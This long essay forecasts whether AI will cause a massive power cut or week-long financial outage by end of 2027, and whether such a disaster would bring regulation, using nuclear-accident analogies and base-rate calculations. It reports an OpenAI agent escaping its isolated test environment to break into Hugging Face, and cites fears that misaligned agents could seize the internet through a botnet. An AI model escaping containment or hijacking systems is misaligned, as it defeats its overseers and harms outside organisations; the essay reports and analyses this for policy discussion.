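Protected copies of records guard against attackers who destroy data. Banks in Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme, save a copy of their customers' accounts every night in a standard format and store it where an intruder on their networks cannot reach or change it. If a bank cannot recover, another company can use the copy to give customers basic access to their money. Sepah would probably have restored service sooner if it had kept a complete copy of this kind.

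Central bank lending keeps the other banks paying in the meantime. In the three-bank example, it raised payments from 60 to 200. The Federal Reserve can create the dollars it lends, so it could cover even a $1 trillion shortfall, though it would have to decide quickly which banks to trust.

All these defences work best when the damage is obvious and staff know which records are right. Anand, Duley and Gai (2026), in *Cybersecurity and financial stability*, describe a trade-off banks face between protection, which keeps attackers out, and resilience, which helps a bank recover once they are in. The length of an outage depends on resilience.

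### False records

An attack on *data integrity*, the correctness of records, alters them so that nobody can tell which are right. A backup site that copies every transaction within seconds will also copy the false ones. During the euro outage, staff wrongly believed for hours that the fault lay in a shared database. They did not switch to the backup because they thought it would copy the same error, so they searched through transactions by hand instead. The search would have taken much longer if the records really had been wrong.

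If an attacker started changing balances at a large bank on 1 March and the bank noticed on 22 March, every nightly copy made since the 1st would contain false balances. The bank could restore the latest copy quickly, but its records would still be wrong. Going back to the last correct copy, from the end of February, would erase three weeks of genuine wages, purchases and bills. At a bank the size of Sepah, which handles more than a billion transactions a month, staff would have to check about 700 million transactions from those three weeks.

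The bank would also have good reason to stay closed while it did so. Fedwire payments are final, so a bank that sent money on the basis of false records could not simply take it back. Eisenbach and colleagues think a bank in that position would be unlikely to keep making payments, and they describe repairing such damage as "an unprecedented task". Loans from the central bank would not help much, because the bank would have money but still not know how much belonged to each customer.

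This is the strongest argument that an outage could last a week, but it has limits. Other banks, card networks and shops keep their own records of the same transactions, which staff could compare with the bank's. Customers would soon complain if money vanished. An attacker would have to make changes small enough to escape notice for weeks but extensive enough to destroy trust in the whole database, which would be difficult. AI might help the attacker work out how unfamiliar banking software stores its data, but it could also help the bank compare records afterwards. None of the outages in the table is known to have involved secretly altered balances, so there is little evidence about how long such a repair would take.

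A week-long outage at one large bank is therefore realistic. To stop most of a country's payments for a week, attackers would probably have to corrupt or destroy records at several of its largest banks, or at a supplier those banks share, and also make the protected backups unusable. Somewhat less damage might be enough if the authorities closed the banks as a precaution.

### How regulators and banks responded to AI in 2026

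In April 2026, days after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest American banks. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* reports that they discussed AI-powered attacks on bank systems and how to prevent them. Some American banks already had access to Mythos, but Walsh said no bank in Australia, Britain or Europe was known to have it then, which left them to defend similar systems without it.

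Moneywise's *Bank executives are losing sleep over the 'patch gap'* quotes Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), as saying of Mythos that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad". Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, called himself "hyperaware" of the risks and said his bank was working with Anthropic and security companies.

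In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, rated the risk of a systemic cyber incident "severe" and issued a formal warning about the most advanced AI models. The ECB warned in November that AI systems able to act on their own could make cyberattacks larger, faster and more sophisticated. In the OMFIF survey that Tronco describes, more than 70 per cent of central banks thought losing their country's biggest payment company for even a single day would seriously endanger the financial system.

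These are mostly warnings and meetings. The banks' main practical response was to repair software faster, at the risk of faulty repairs. Testing and installing a fix can take a bank days or weeks, according to Moneywise. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, blamed a run of banking glitches in November, the month of JPMorgan's outage, on security upgrades that banks were making in real time because of AI. He assured customers that their money was safe, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

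His explanation is plausible and has a precedent. According to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026), the euro payment system T2 failed twice within eight days in the summer of 2026, once for about 40 minutes, and the ECB traced both failures to the same software update. The ECB did not link that update to AI. But if AI forces banks to install many more fixes, short outages like these should become more common. They are unlikely to last a week, since staff can usually reverse a faulty update once they identify it.

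Regulators did less, at least publicly, about how people would pay if payment systems stopped. In the OMFIF survey, 71 per cent of central banks named offline payments among the issues that most needed public-sector intervention. A country with offline payments could keep its shops open during an outage that would otherwise be a crisis.

### Fraud as the likelier harm

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that AI-enabled fraud is a more immediate threat than the hacking of banks that officials are worried about. AI can cheaply imitate the voice of a relative or employer and persuade thousands of people to transfer money themselves. The bank's checks often fail because the real customer approved the payment. In *The Mythos meeting focused on the wrong AI risk to banks*, Wagman (2026) expects losses to head towards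 trillions of dollars in the coming years but gives no calculation.

She is very probably right that fraud is more likely, because it is already happening and needs no rare skill. She calls it a parallel danger and does not claim it is the greater one. Axios reports that fraudsters were already ahead of the banks, but still considers an attack on financial infrastructure the bigger threat.

Fraud moves money through a system that keeps working, so fraud alone would not fulfil Hinton's forecast. It is closer to the theft he described in 2025 than to the outage he described in 2026. If banks responded to a sudden wave of fraud by blocking most transfers, they could cause an outage, but they could also end it by lifting the block.

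## Whether such a disaster would make governments act

Hinton expected an AI disaster to get the attention of most world leaders, and past disasters suggest he is right. But disasters have produced good rules much less reliably, and governments have sometimes drawn opposite conclusions from the same accident.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open. A control-room light wrongly indicated that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. A thick containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. People nearby received a smaller average dose than they would from a chest X-ray, and most studies have found no effect on their health.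 Even so, about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes, and the clean-up took 14 years.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a safety test. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the American security institute CNAS, attributes the explosion to a flawed reactor design and a series of operators' mistakes, which officials then made worse. The reactor had no full containment building. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the World Health Organization estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die of cancer, though other estimates are higher. Soviet authorities, and later those of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, permanently relocated about 350,000 people.

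| | Three Mile Island | Agent incidents of summer 2026 | Chernobyl | Week-long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None known | None | 30 within months, perhaps thousands later | Probably some, mostly indirect |
| Lasting damage | One ruined reactor | Very little | A large area still closed to residents | Little, if equipment and records survive |
| Visibility | National news the same day | No interruption that the public noticed | Secret for two days, until a Swedish plant detected radiation | Obvious at once |
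| Cause | Clear within months | Clear once OpenAI checked its own tests | Obviously a reactor, but experts argued for years about why | Possibly unclear for months |

Hinton compared the summer's incidents with Three Mile Island, and they were alike in doing little damage while pointing to something worse. They differed in how much they frightened the public, since nobody fled their home over the break-in at Hugging Face, as people did at Three Mile Island. The comparison may also understate the AI companies' failure. The containment at Three Mile Island held, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate it, and the damage was small because of what the agent did afterwards.

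The two nuclear accidents were also largely unrelated. They involved different reactor designs in different countries, and the first did not make the second more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a closer connection between the summer's incidents and a later disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September 2026, which puts the possible takeover between March and September 2027, inside Hinton's forecast window.

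### Whether a recoverable outage deserves the name

A week without banks or a large brownout would do far less lasting damage than Chernobyl did. People still cannot live near the reactor forty years later, while most customers would have their money or electricity back within days.

A long power cut in severe weather could kill more people at first than the Chernobyl explosion did, although the grid would recover completely. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, many of them linked to the power cuts. That is about eight times the number who died in the first months after Chernobyl. A week-long payments outage in mild weather might kill very few.

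Hinton was talking about the effect on politicians, and the name is defensible for that purpose. An outage would directly affect far more people than either nuclear accident did, and no government could keep it secret. But Chernobyl stayed in people's minds partly because they feared cancer years later and because the town beside the plant was abandoned. An outage would leave nothing like that behind once it ended, so leaders might lose interest sooner than Hinton expects.

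### Other people's AI disasters

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same comparison months before Hinton. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as saying that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called such a disaster "the best case" because governments would then regulate. In June 2026 Russell wrote in the Guardian that governments should not wait for a catastrophe, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). He wanted companies to have to obtain a licence and meet minimum safety standards before building and releasing the most advanced systems.

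Wired reported that summer that researchers in China were also increasingly worried about a "Chernobyl" moment in the race for superhuman AI. Angus's *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence* quotes one who compared the race to driving ever faster "while the road gets narrower and the fog gets thicker". CNAS had applied the Chernobyl comparison to China itself in 2023, with more emphasis on official secrecy and weak safety practices. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) applied it to military AI, after the fighting in Iran and Ukraine.

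In February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compared a possible AI disaster to a different accident, the burning of the Hindenburg airship in 1937. His examples were a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered hack that grounds the world's airlines, and an AI mistake that ruins a company, as a single trader ruined Barings Bank in 1995. Only the airline hack resembles Hinton's examples. Wooldridge feared that AI could lose public confidence as airships did after the Hindenburg fire, when people stopped using them. Hinton hopes fear will lead to safety rules, but it could also lead people to reject useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

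### From a disaster to a law

The hope that a disaster would lead to proper regulation depends on four premises:

1. The event happens.
2. The public learns that AI caused it.
3. Leaders conclude that AI needs regulation.
4. They act in time, and the rules they make are good ones.

In the quoted words, Hinton commits himself only to the event and to leaders taking notice, but he also wants stricter safety requirements, which depend on all four steps. Suppose the event has happened and each remaining step is 60 per cent likely if the one before it succeeds. The chance of good regulation would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is only illustrative, but it shows how someone could be fairly confident about every step and still be wrong to expect good regulation.

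It may be hard to show publicly that AI caused such a disaster. It was fairly easy for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had records of its own test, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with that test. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no records with any AI company. Experts needed ten months to explain the Iberian blackout, even though no attacker had tried to mislead them.

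Chernobyl was easier for governments to act on because everyone knew from the first week that a nuclear reactor had exploded, even though its exact cause was disputed for years. In 1986 an international panel of experts put most of the blame on the operators, and six years later it shifted much of that blame to the reactor's design. After a brownout, people might not know whether AI had been involved at all, and companies would have good reason to emphasize that doubt.

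Leaders who have identified the cause still have to choose a remedy. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this in *After Disaster* (1997), using American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called a disaster a *focusing event* if it is sudden, rare, and either harmful or a warning of greater harm, and if the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. Hinton's examples would fit this definition well. Birkland found that such events quickly put a problem on the political agenda, but that new laws depend heavily on whether organised groups already have proposals and can use the event to promote them.

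The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is the standard example of a disaster that made a government act. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law 17 months after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. Television footage of oil-covered birds made the harm hard to dispute. At Three Mile Island, the harm was invisible and disputed. Opponents of nuclear power could say the accident proved them right, and so could supporters, because the containment had worked. An outage would be as visible as an oil spill, but AI's part in it would be harder to see.

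### What governments did after 1979 and 1986

The United States responded quickly to Three Mile Island. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry two weeks after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had authority over every reactor in the country, stopped issuing new operating licences for a time and later required better training, clearer control rooms and emergency plans. Electricity companies set up their own inspection body before the end of the year. They went on to start up about 50 reactors that were already under construction or awaiting licences, but they ordered almost no new ones for decades. The accident only partly explains the lack of new orders, because the companies had already been cancelling orders for years over rising costs.

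Countries responded differently to the Chernobyl disaster. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. West Germany created an environment ministry within six weeks but kept its reactors, and Germany closed the last of them only in 2023. France kept building reactors. The Soviet Union improved its remaining Chernobyl-type reactors and kept using them, including those at Chernobyl, where the last one ran until 2000.

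Radioactive fallout reached both France and West Germany, so the disaster alone cannot explain why they chose differently. West Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, while France had a state electricity company that had already committed to reactors. Even a firm decision may not last. After Three Mile Island, Sweden decided to close all its reactors by 2010, but it still has six.

After Chernobyl, countries agreed fastest on the rules that burdened them least. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. They did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

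If AI follows this pattern, a disaster would probably push each country further in the direction it already favored. The European Union has had an AI law since 2024 and could tighten it. But the law mainly covers systems that companies put on the market, and the most advanced developers are American. Hinton's exception for Trump therefore matters a great deal, because most of the leaders he expects to take notice could not regulate those companies directly.

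### What followed the agent incidents of 2026

The summer's break-ins are a small test of Hinton's argument, because AI clearly caused them. The companies reacted first. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had experienced the Hugging Face incident "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some of its training, Nolan reported on 2 September (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

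On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune, they turned to the government because a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, and the companies wanted neutral checks that would hold all of them to the same rules. By September such pleas were common. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

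Amodei's call to slow down followed in mid-September. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He gave the incident as one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build new AI.

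The incidents clearly caused OpenAI's pause, but the campaign for regulation had already begun. On 4 June, Anthropic called on the leading companies to slow or temporarily stop their most advanced development, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). That month Amodei also cited Mythos Preview as evidence that AI could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. The break-ins then made the existing argument more urgent and gave its supporters an example, which is how Birkland thought focusing events usually work.

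The federal government's response was mild. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A few days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down broader cooperation with Beijing. The United States and China did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, much as governments in 1986 agreed first to tell one another about accidents.

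The inspection body that American nuclear companies founded in 1979 has a good reputation, but Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this self-regulation worked partly because a government regulator backed it and could close a plant. No American agency has comparable power over AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

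In November, Amodei asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, placing outside evaluators in companies, limits on AI that develops its own successors, and control over the overall pace of progress. He still opposed a complete pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

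By early December Congress had three major proposals before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. That provision closely fits the Hugging Face case, but this does not prove that the incident inspired it.

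None of the three had become law more than four months after OpenAI's admission. This fits Hinton's view that only something much larger will move politicians. Amodei likewise wrote that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. The delay shows that an incident with a clear cause but no serious harm is not enough to bring quick legislation. More encouragingly for Hinton, Congress now has bills ready, which it would need to act quickly after a disaster.

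Even a law passed quickly might take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about half a year after the period Hinton's forecast covers.

### Other conclusions leaders might draw

After a large power cut, the public might blame a foreign government more than AI, and might well be right to. Leaders might then respond with sanctions, retaliation or more spending on cyber weapons, and see AI regulation as helping the enemy. American technology companies have made a similar argument before. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after a scandal over users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Kennedy reports that Hinton was not convinced when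 Anthropic argued for pressing on in case China got there first, and that he wanted to slow everything down.

Governments could also respond with secrecy. In 2026, Angus writes, Trump cut off other countries' access to Anthropic's latest models because they were so good at getting into computer systems. Such a restriction may keep a model from some attackers, but also from foreign banks and electricity companies that could use it to find their own weaknesses. After a disaster, a government might move the most capable models into military programmes, where outside evaluators could not check them. The danger would be just as great, and the public would know less about it.

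Hasty rules are another risk. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans argued for many years about its surveillance powers. Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the switch to other fuels, mainly coal, had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Lawmakers could make a similar mistake if they wrote an AI law in a panic. For example, a ban on models that can find software flaws would stop honest companies from using them to fix those flaws, while criminals kept using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

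A weak rule would do less harm but might miss the problem. Rules that apply only to public releases would not have fully covered the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. Toh (2026) therefore argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. Shortly before, Toh (2026) had called in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* for an investigation of the failures to inform regulation. An inquiry takes time, but it makes a law aimed at the wrong problem less likely.

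### Regulating before a disaster

Few of the people who expect an AI Chernobyl think governments should wait for one. An MIT scientist told Wired, "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment" (quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, 2026). Angus asks in what world anyone would hope for such an event to bring people to their senses. Carson (2026) urges Congress to listen to the developers before it is too late in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*. A former British defence secretary goes further and argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

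The main reason for acting early is that nobody can choose the size of the first disaster. People would recover from Hinton's two examples and could then do better. They might not get a second chance after an engineered virus or an AI system they could no longer control. Even the disasters Hinton describes would kill people and cause large financial losses, and governments might draw the wrong conclusion from them.

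David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, criticised Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. His concern has some basis, since a regulator that does not yet know which failures to expect may delay useful products and still miss the dangerous ones. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

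Nuclear power was one of the industries regulated early. In 1954, 25 years before the Three Mile Island accident, a law required American companies to get a government licence to build a commercial reactor. Licensing did not prevent the accident, but the reactor had a containment building, and when the core melted, a regulator already had the power to make every other plant change.

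## How likely either event is by the end of 2027

There is roughly a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused power cut large enough to fit Hinton's description by the end of 2027, and perhaps a 2 or 3 per cent chance of a country losing its payment systems for a week. These are rough judgements that depend heavily on what counts as a massive brownout, a failed financial system or an event caused by AI, none of which Hinton defined.

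### What would count

Hinton supplied the deadline and the one-week length of the financial outage. The two-hour minimum in the table comes from a question run by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which asks large groups of people to predict events. The other thresholds are this article's own, and different ones could also be reasonable.

| | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 1 million people for more than 24 hours, or 10 million for at least 2 hours | 100,000 people for at least 2 hours |
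| Financial outage | Most people in one country cannot pay by card or transfer for seven days | One large bank cannot provide most of its usual services for seven days |
| AI's role | The outage would probably not have happened without AI | AI played some part |

An event can qualify under the strict version in two ways because a 24-hour minimum alone would exclude a repeat of the Iberian blackout. Spain restored nearly all its supply within 19 hours, but nearly everyone would call a blackout that affected 55 million people massive.

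Even the strict version, a million people without power for a day, requires a far smaller power cut than some that researchers have studied. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which it estimates would require cutting off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is nearly 17 billion person-hours without power, about 700 times the 24 million in the strict version. The strict version is still 12 times larger in person-hours than the Ukrainian power cut of 2015.

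AI's role is the hardest part to judge. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, uses a simpler rule, which counts an event if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the details to it, but not if the AI serves only as a "research assistant". Investigators with the attacker's files could apply that rule fairly easily. But it would exclude a case in which AI gave an unskilled attacker the one piece of knowledge they lacked, which is a large part of what worries security experts.

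### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures began eight days after the interview appeared, and some people wondered whether Hinton's forecast was already coming true. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the dates and explanations.

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun that summer |
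| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stayed grounded across the US for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions arrived late | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services stopped for a time | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified messages went down | Scheduled maintenance, or urgent patching |

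None of these failures meets even the looser version. Nobody lost electricity, and JPMorgan's customers faced delays, not a week without most services. The Trump administration said there was "zero" sign that the failures were linked or that criminals or other hostile groups had caused them. Microsoft said neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage.

The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. AI had recently helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance, which could include patching, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If Clayton was right, the outage passes the looser test for AI's role and possibly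 the strict one, since people wouldn't have rushed to install the fixes if the flaws hadn't been found. It would fail Manifold's test, because people installed the fixes. Whatever its cause, the outage was too small to count under any version.

Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, wrote that "the scary part" was that the outages weren't attacks. He has a point about short outages, because AI keeps finding flaws in software that almost everyone uses, and a faulty repair can cause an outage. One such flaw, in the programming language Java, led to another urgent American notice on 17 November. But engineers can usually undo a faulty repair, so more short outages don't make a week-long one much more likely.

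Real attacks also made the news that month. On 24 November, for example, an anonymous source told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system, but the source described no outage. Neither of Hinton's events appears to have happened by 5 December, and an event that fully matched his description of either would have been hard to miss.

### What the past record implies

A forecast naturally starts with how often the event has happened before. Four power cuts since December 2015 might count as earlier examples, but none is known to meet the strict version. Those in western Ukraine in 2015, Kyiv in 2016 and Caracas in 2026 were too small or too brief. The fourth was in October 2022, when a cyberattack cut some power in Ukraine during Russian missile strikes. The security company Mandiant investigated the attack but did not publish the size of the outage.

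So the count is very probably zero for the 10.9 years from 23 December 2015 to 3 November 2026. A rate of zero would mean that the event can never happen, so statisticians often count half an event instead. That gives a rate of 0.5 ÷ 10.9, or 0.046 a year, which is about one event every 22 years.

The forecast window is 1.16 years, so the expected number of events in it is 0.046 × 1.16, or 0.053. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.053), or about 5 per cent.

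The same formula also gives the event rate needed for a 50 per cent chance. The expected number of events would have to be 0.69, because e^(−0.69) is one half. Dividing 0.69 by 1.16 years gives 0.60 events a year, 13 times the past rate.

| Rate compared with the past | Events a year | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.046 | 5% |
| Twice | 0.09 | 10% |
| 4 times | 0.18 | 19% |
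| 13 times | 0.60 | 50% |

Counting half an event is only a convention, and counting a whole one would double the result to 10 per cent. A more generous estimate uses the highest rate that would not make the record very surprising. At 0.27 events a year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 10.9 years, and that rate gives a 27 per cent chance over the forecast window. Even a generous reading of the past record therefore can't support Hinton's "we'll see", so he has to believe that the rate has risen steeply.

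No cyberattack is known to have stopped a country's payments for a week since 2015 either, so the calculation gives the financial outage the same 5 per cent. It would give that figure even for an attack that blacked out every country on Earth, because with a count of zero the result depends only on the length of the record. Near misses are a better guide to which event is likelier, and they suggest it is the power cuts. An accident has blacked out two countries, while the longest euro settlement failure lasted 11 hours, less than a tenth of a week. If no week-long payments attack has happened since 1995, the same method also gives a lower figure for finance, about 2 per cent.

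Looser thresholds raise the chance considerably. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid meets the looser size and duration, so the count becomes one and a half and the chance 15 per cent. The rate would have to rise only about fourfold for the chance to reach 50 per cent. The looser financial version also has at least one precedent, the 2025 attack on Bank Sepah, so its chance is at least 15 per cent. None of these percentages accounts for AI's role, and AI had no known part in either attack.

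### What could multiply the rate

The past is a poor guide here because attackers' abilities have changed quickly. Nearly all of those 10.9 years passed before any AI model could finish a simulated attack on a company.

The rate of large power cuts depends on how many groups can attack a grid, how often each one tries, and how often an attempt causes a large power cut. If AI doubled the number of able groups, doubled how often each one tried, and tripled their chance of success, the rate would be 12 times as high. A multiple of 13 is therefore not absurd, because it would not require an extreme change in any one factor.

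The strongest evidence is for a rise in attempted attacks, though it is recent. Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, but its figures for the year to August show no sharp rise in serious attacks. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports 1,831 notifications of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. The agency had counted 204 nationally significant incidents the year before, although a change in how it classifies them may explain some of the fall.

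There are also signs that attackers can reach physical equipment at many sites. The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* mentions hacking attacks on supermarkets across Europe, and shops in Sweden had to throw away food on 2 November after their refrigerators warmed up. An attack in Poland in December 2025 came closer to disaster. According to Constantin, the NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked, although the Polish investigators' similar figure was for customers who might have lost heating. If the attack had succeeded, it would have met the looser definition of a massive brownout but probably not the strict one.

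The evidence is weakest for the third factor. AI seems to help attackers break in much more than it helps them turn a break-in into a regional collapse, which is what distinguishes Hinton's event from the hundreds of incidents agencies already handle each year.

War may affect the likelihood of a power cut as much as AI does. All four candidate power cuts happened during an armed conflict or a military raid, which fits the restraint that states show in peacetime. A new war could raise the rate even if AI played no part, and it would then be hard to say that AI had caused a power cut. Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports former NSA head Paul Nakasone's concern that, despite peacetime restraint, a state with access to another country's food and water systems might lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage by accident. The same could happen inside a power company, and the summer's break-ins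 make this easier to believe.

Defenders will change too. Martin reports that the NCSC is planning a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in British infrastructure. In its annual review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them. Dave Chismon's warning that AI helps attackers more for now could still be right if defenders win only in the long run. The forecast period is short, and many power companies will spend most of it catching up.

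A rise of two to four times seems reasonable on this evidence, which gives a chance of 10 to 19 per cent. Nobody has measured the rise, and a higher estimate would be reasonable for anyone who thinks AI will soon solve the last step as it solved the earlier ones.

### Other forecasts

The NCSC's own forecast sounds much more confident than this. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years". The underlying judgement is that a ransomware attack on such infrastructure using AI-powered malware is "highly likely", which means a chance of about 80 to 90 per cent on the standard scale shared by British intelligence analysts. The deadline is less clear. Two years from November 2026 would run well into 2028, but EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says "before 2028",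 which matches Hinton's deadline.

The NCSC's claim is much weaker than Hinton's because almost any such attack would satisfy it, even one that caused no power cut. For example, a water company might lose its billing records for a weekend while the taps keep running. EconoTimes also reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. If each such incident had only a 1 per cent chance of involving ransomware of this kind, the chance of at least one among 200 would be 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent.

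Questions on forecasting websites are closer to Hinton's warning, though none seems to match either of his events. RAND's question covered attacks on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries that substantially involved AI, but it excluded attacks by criminals with no ties to a state. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked about a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster. Other Metaculus questions include *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) (LLMs are language models such as ChatGPT) and *Will an attack on the electrical grid cause an extended power outage*.

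| Event | Forecasters' estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked, AI-enabled attack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country | 4% | Did not happen |
| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 1% | Did not happen |
| Major cyberattack makes important use of a language model before 2025 | Under 1% | Did not happen |
| Attack on the grid causes a long power cut in a major US city | 5% | Did not happen |
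| Attack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout before 2028 | 9 to 11% in October 2025 | Open |
| AI malfunction kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion before 2032 | 40% in October 2025 | Open |

The four closed questions are weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because someone who answers "no" to every question about rare disasters will nearly always score well. The two open questions are more useful. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the blackout estimate comes to about 5 per cent for a period as long as Hinton's, and the malfunction estimate to about 9 per cent. Forecasters might have given a higher number for a question that matched Hinton's forecast, because the blackout question covers only one country and only attacks aimed at AI systems, and the malfunction question leaves out deliberate attacks. Both estimates also predate the incidents and test results of 2026.

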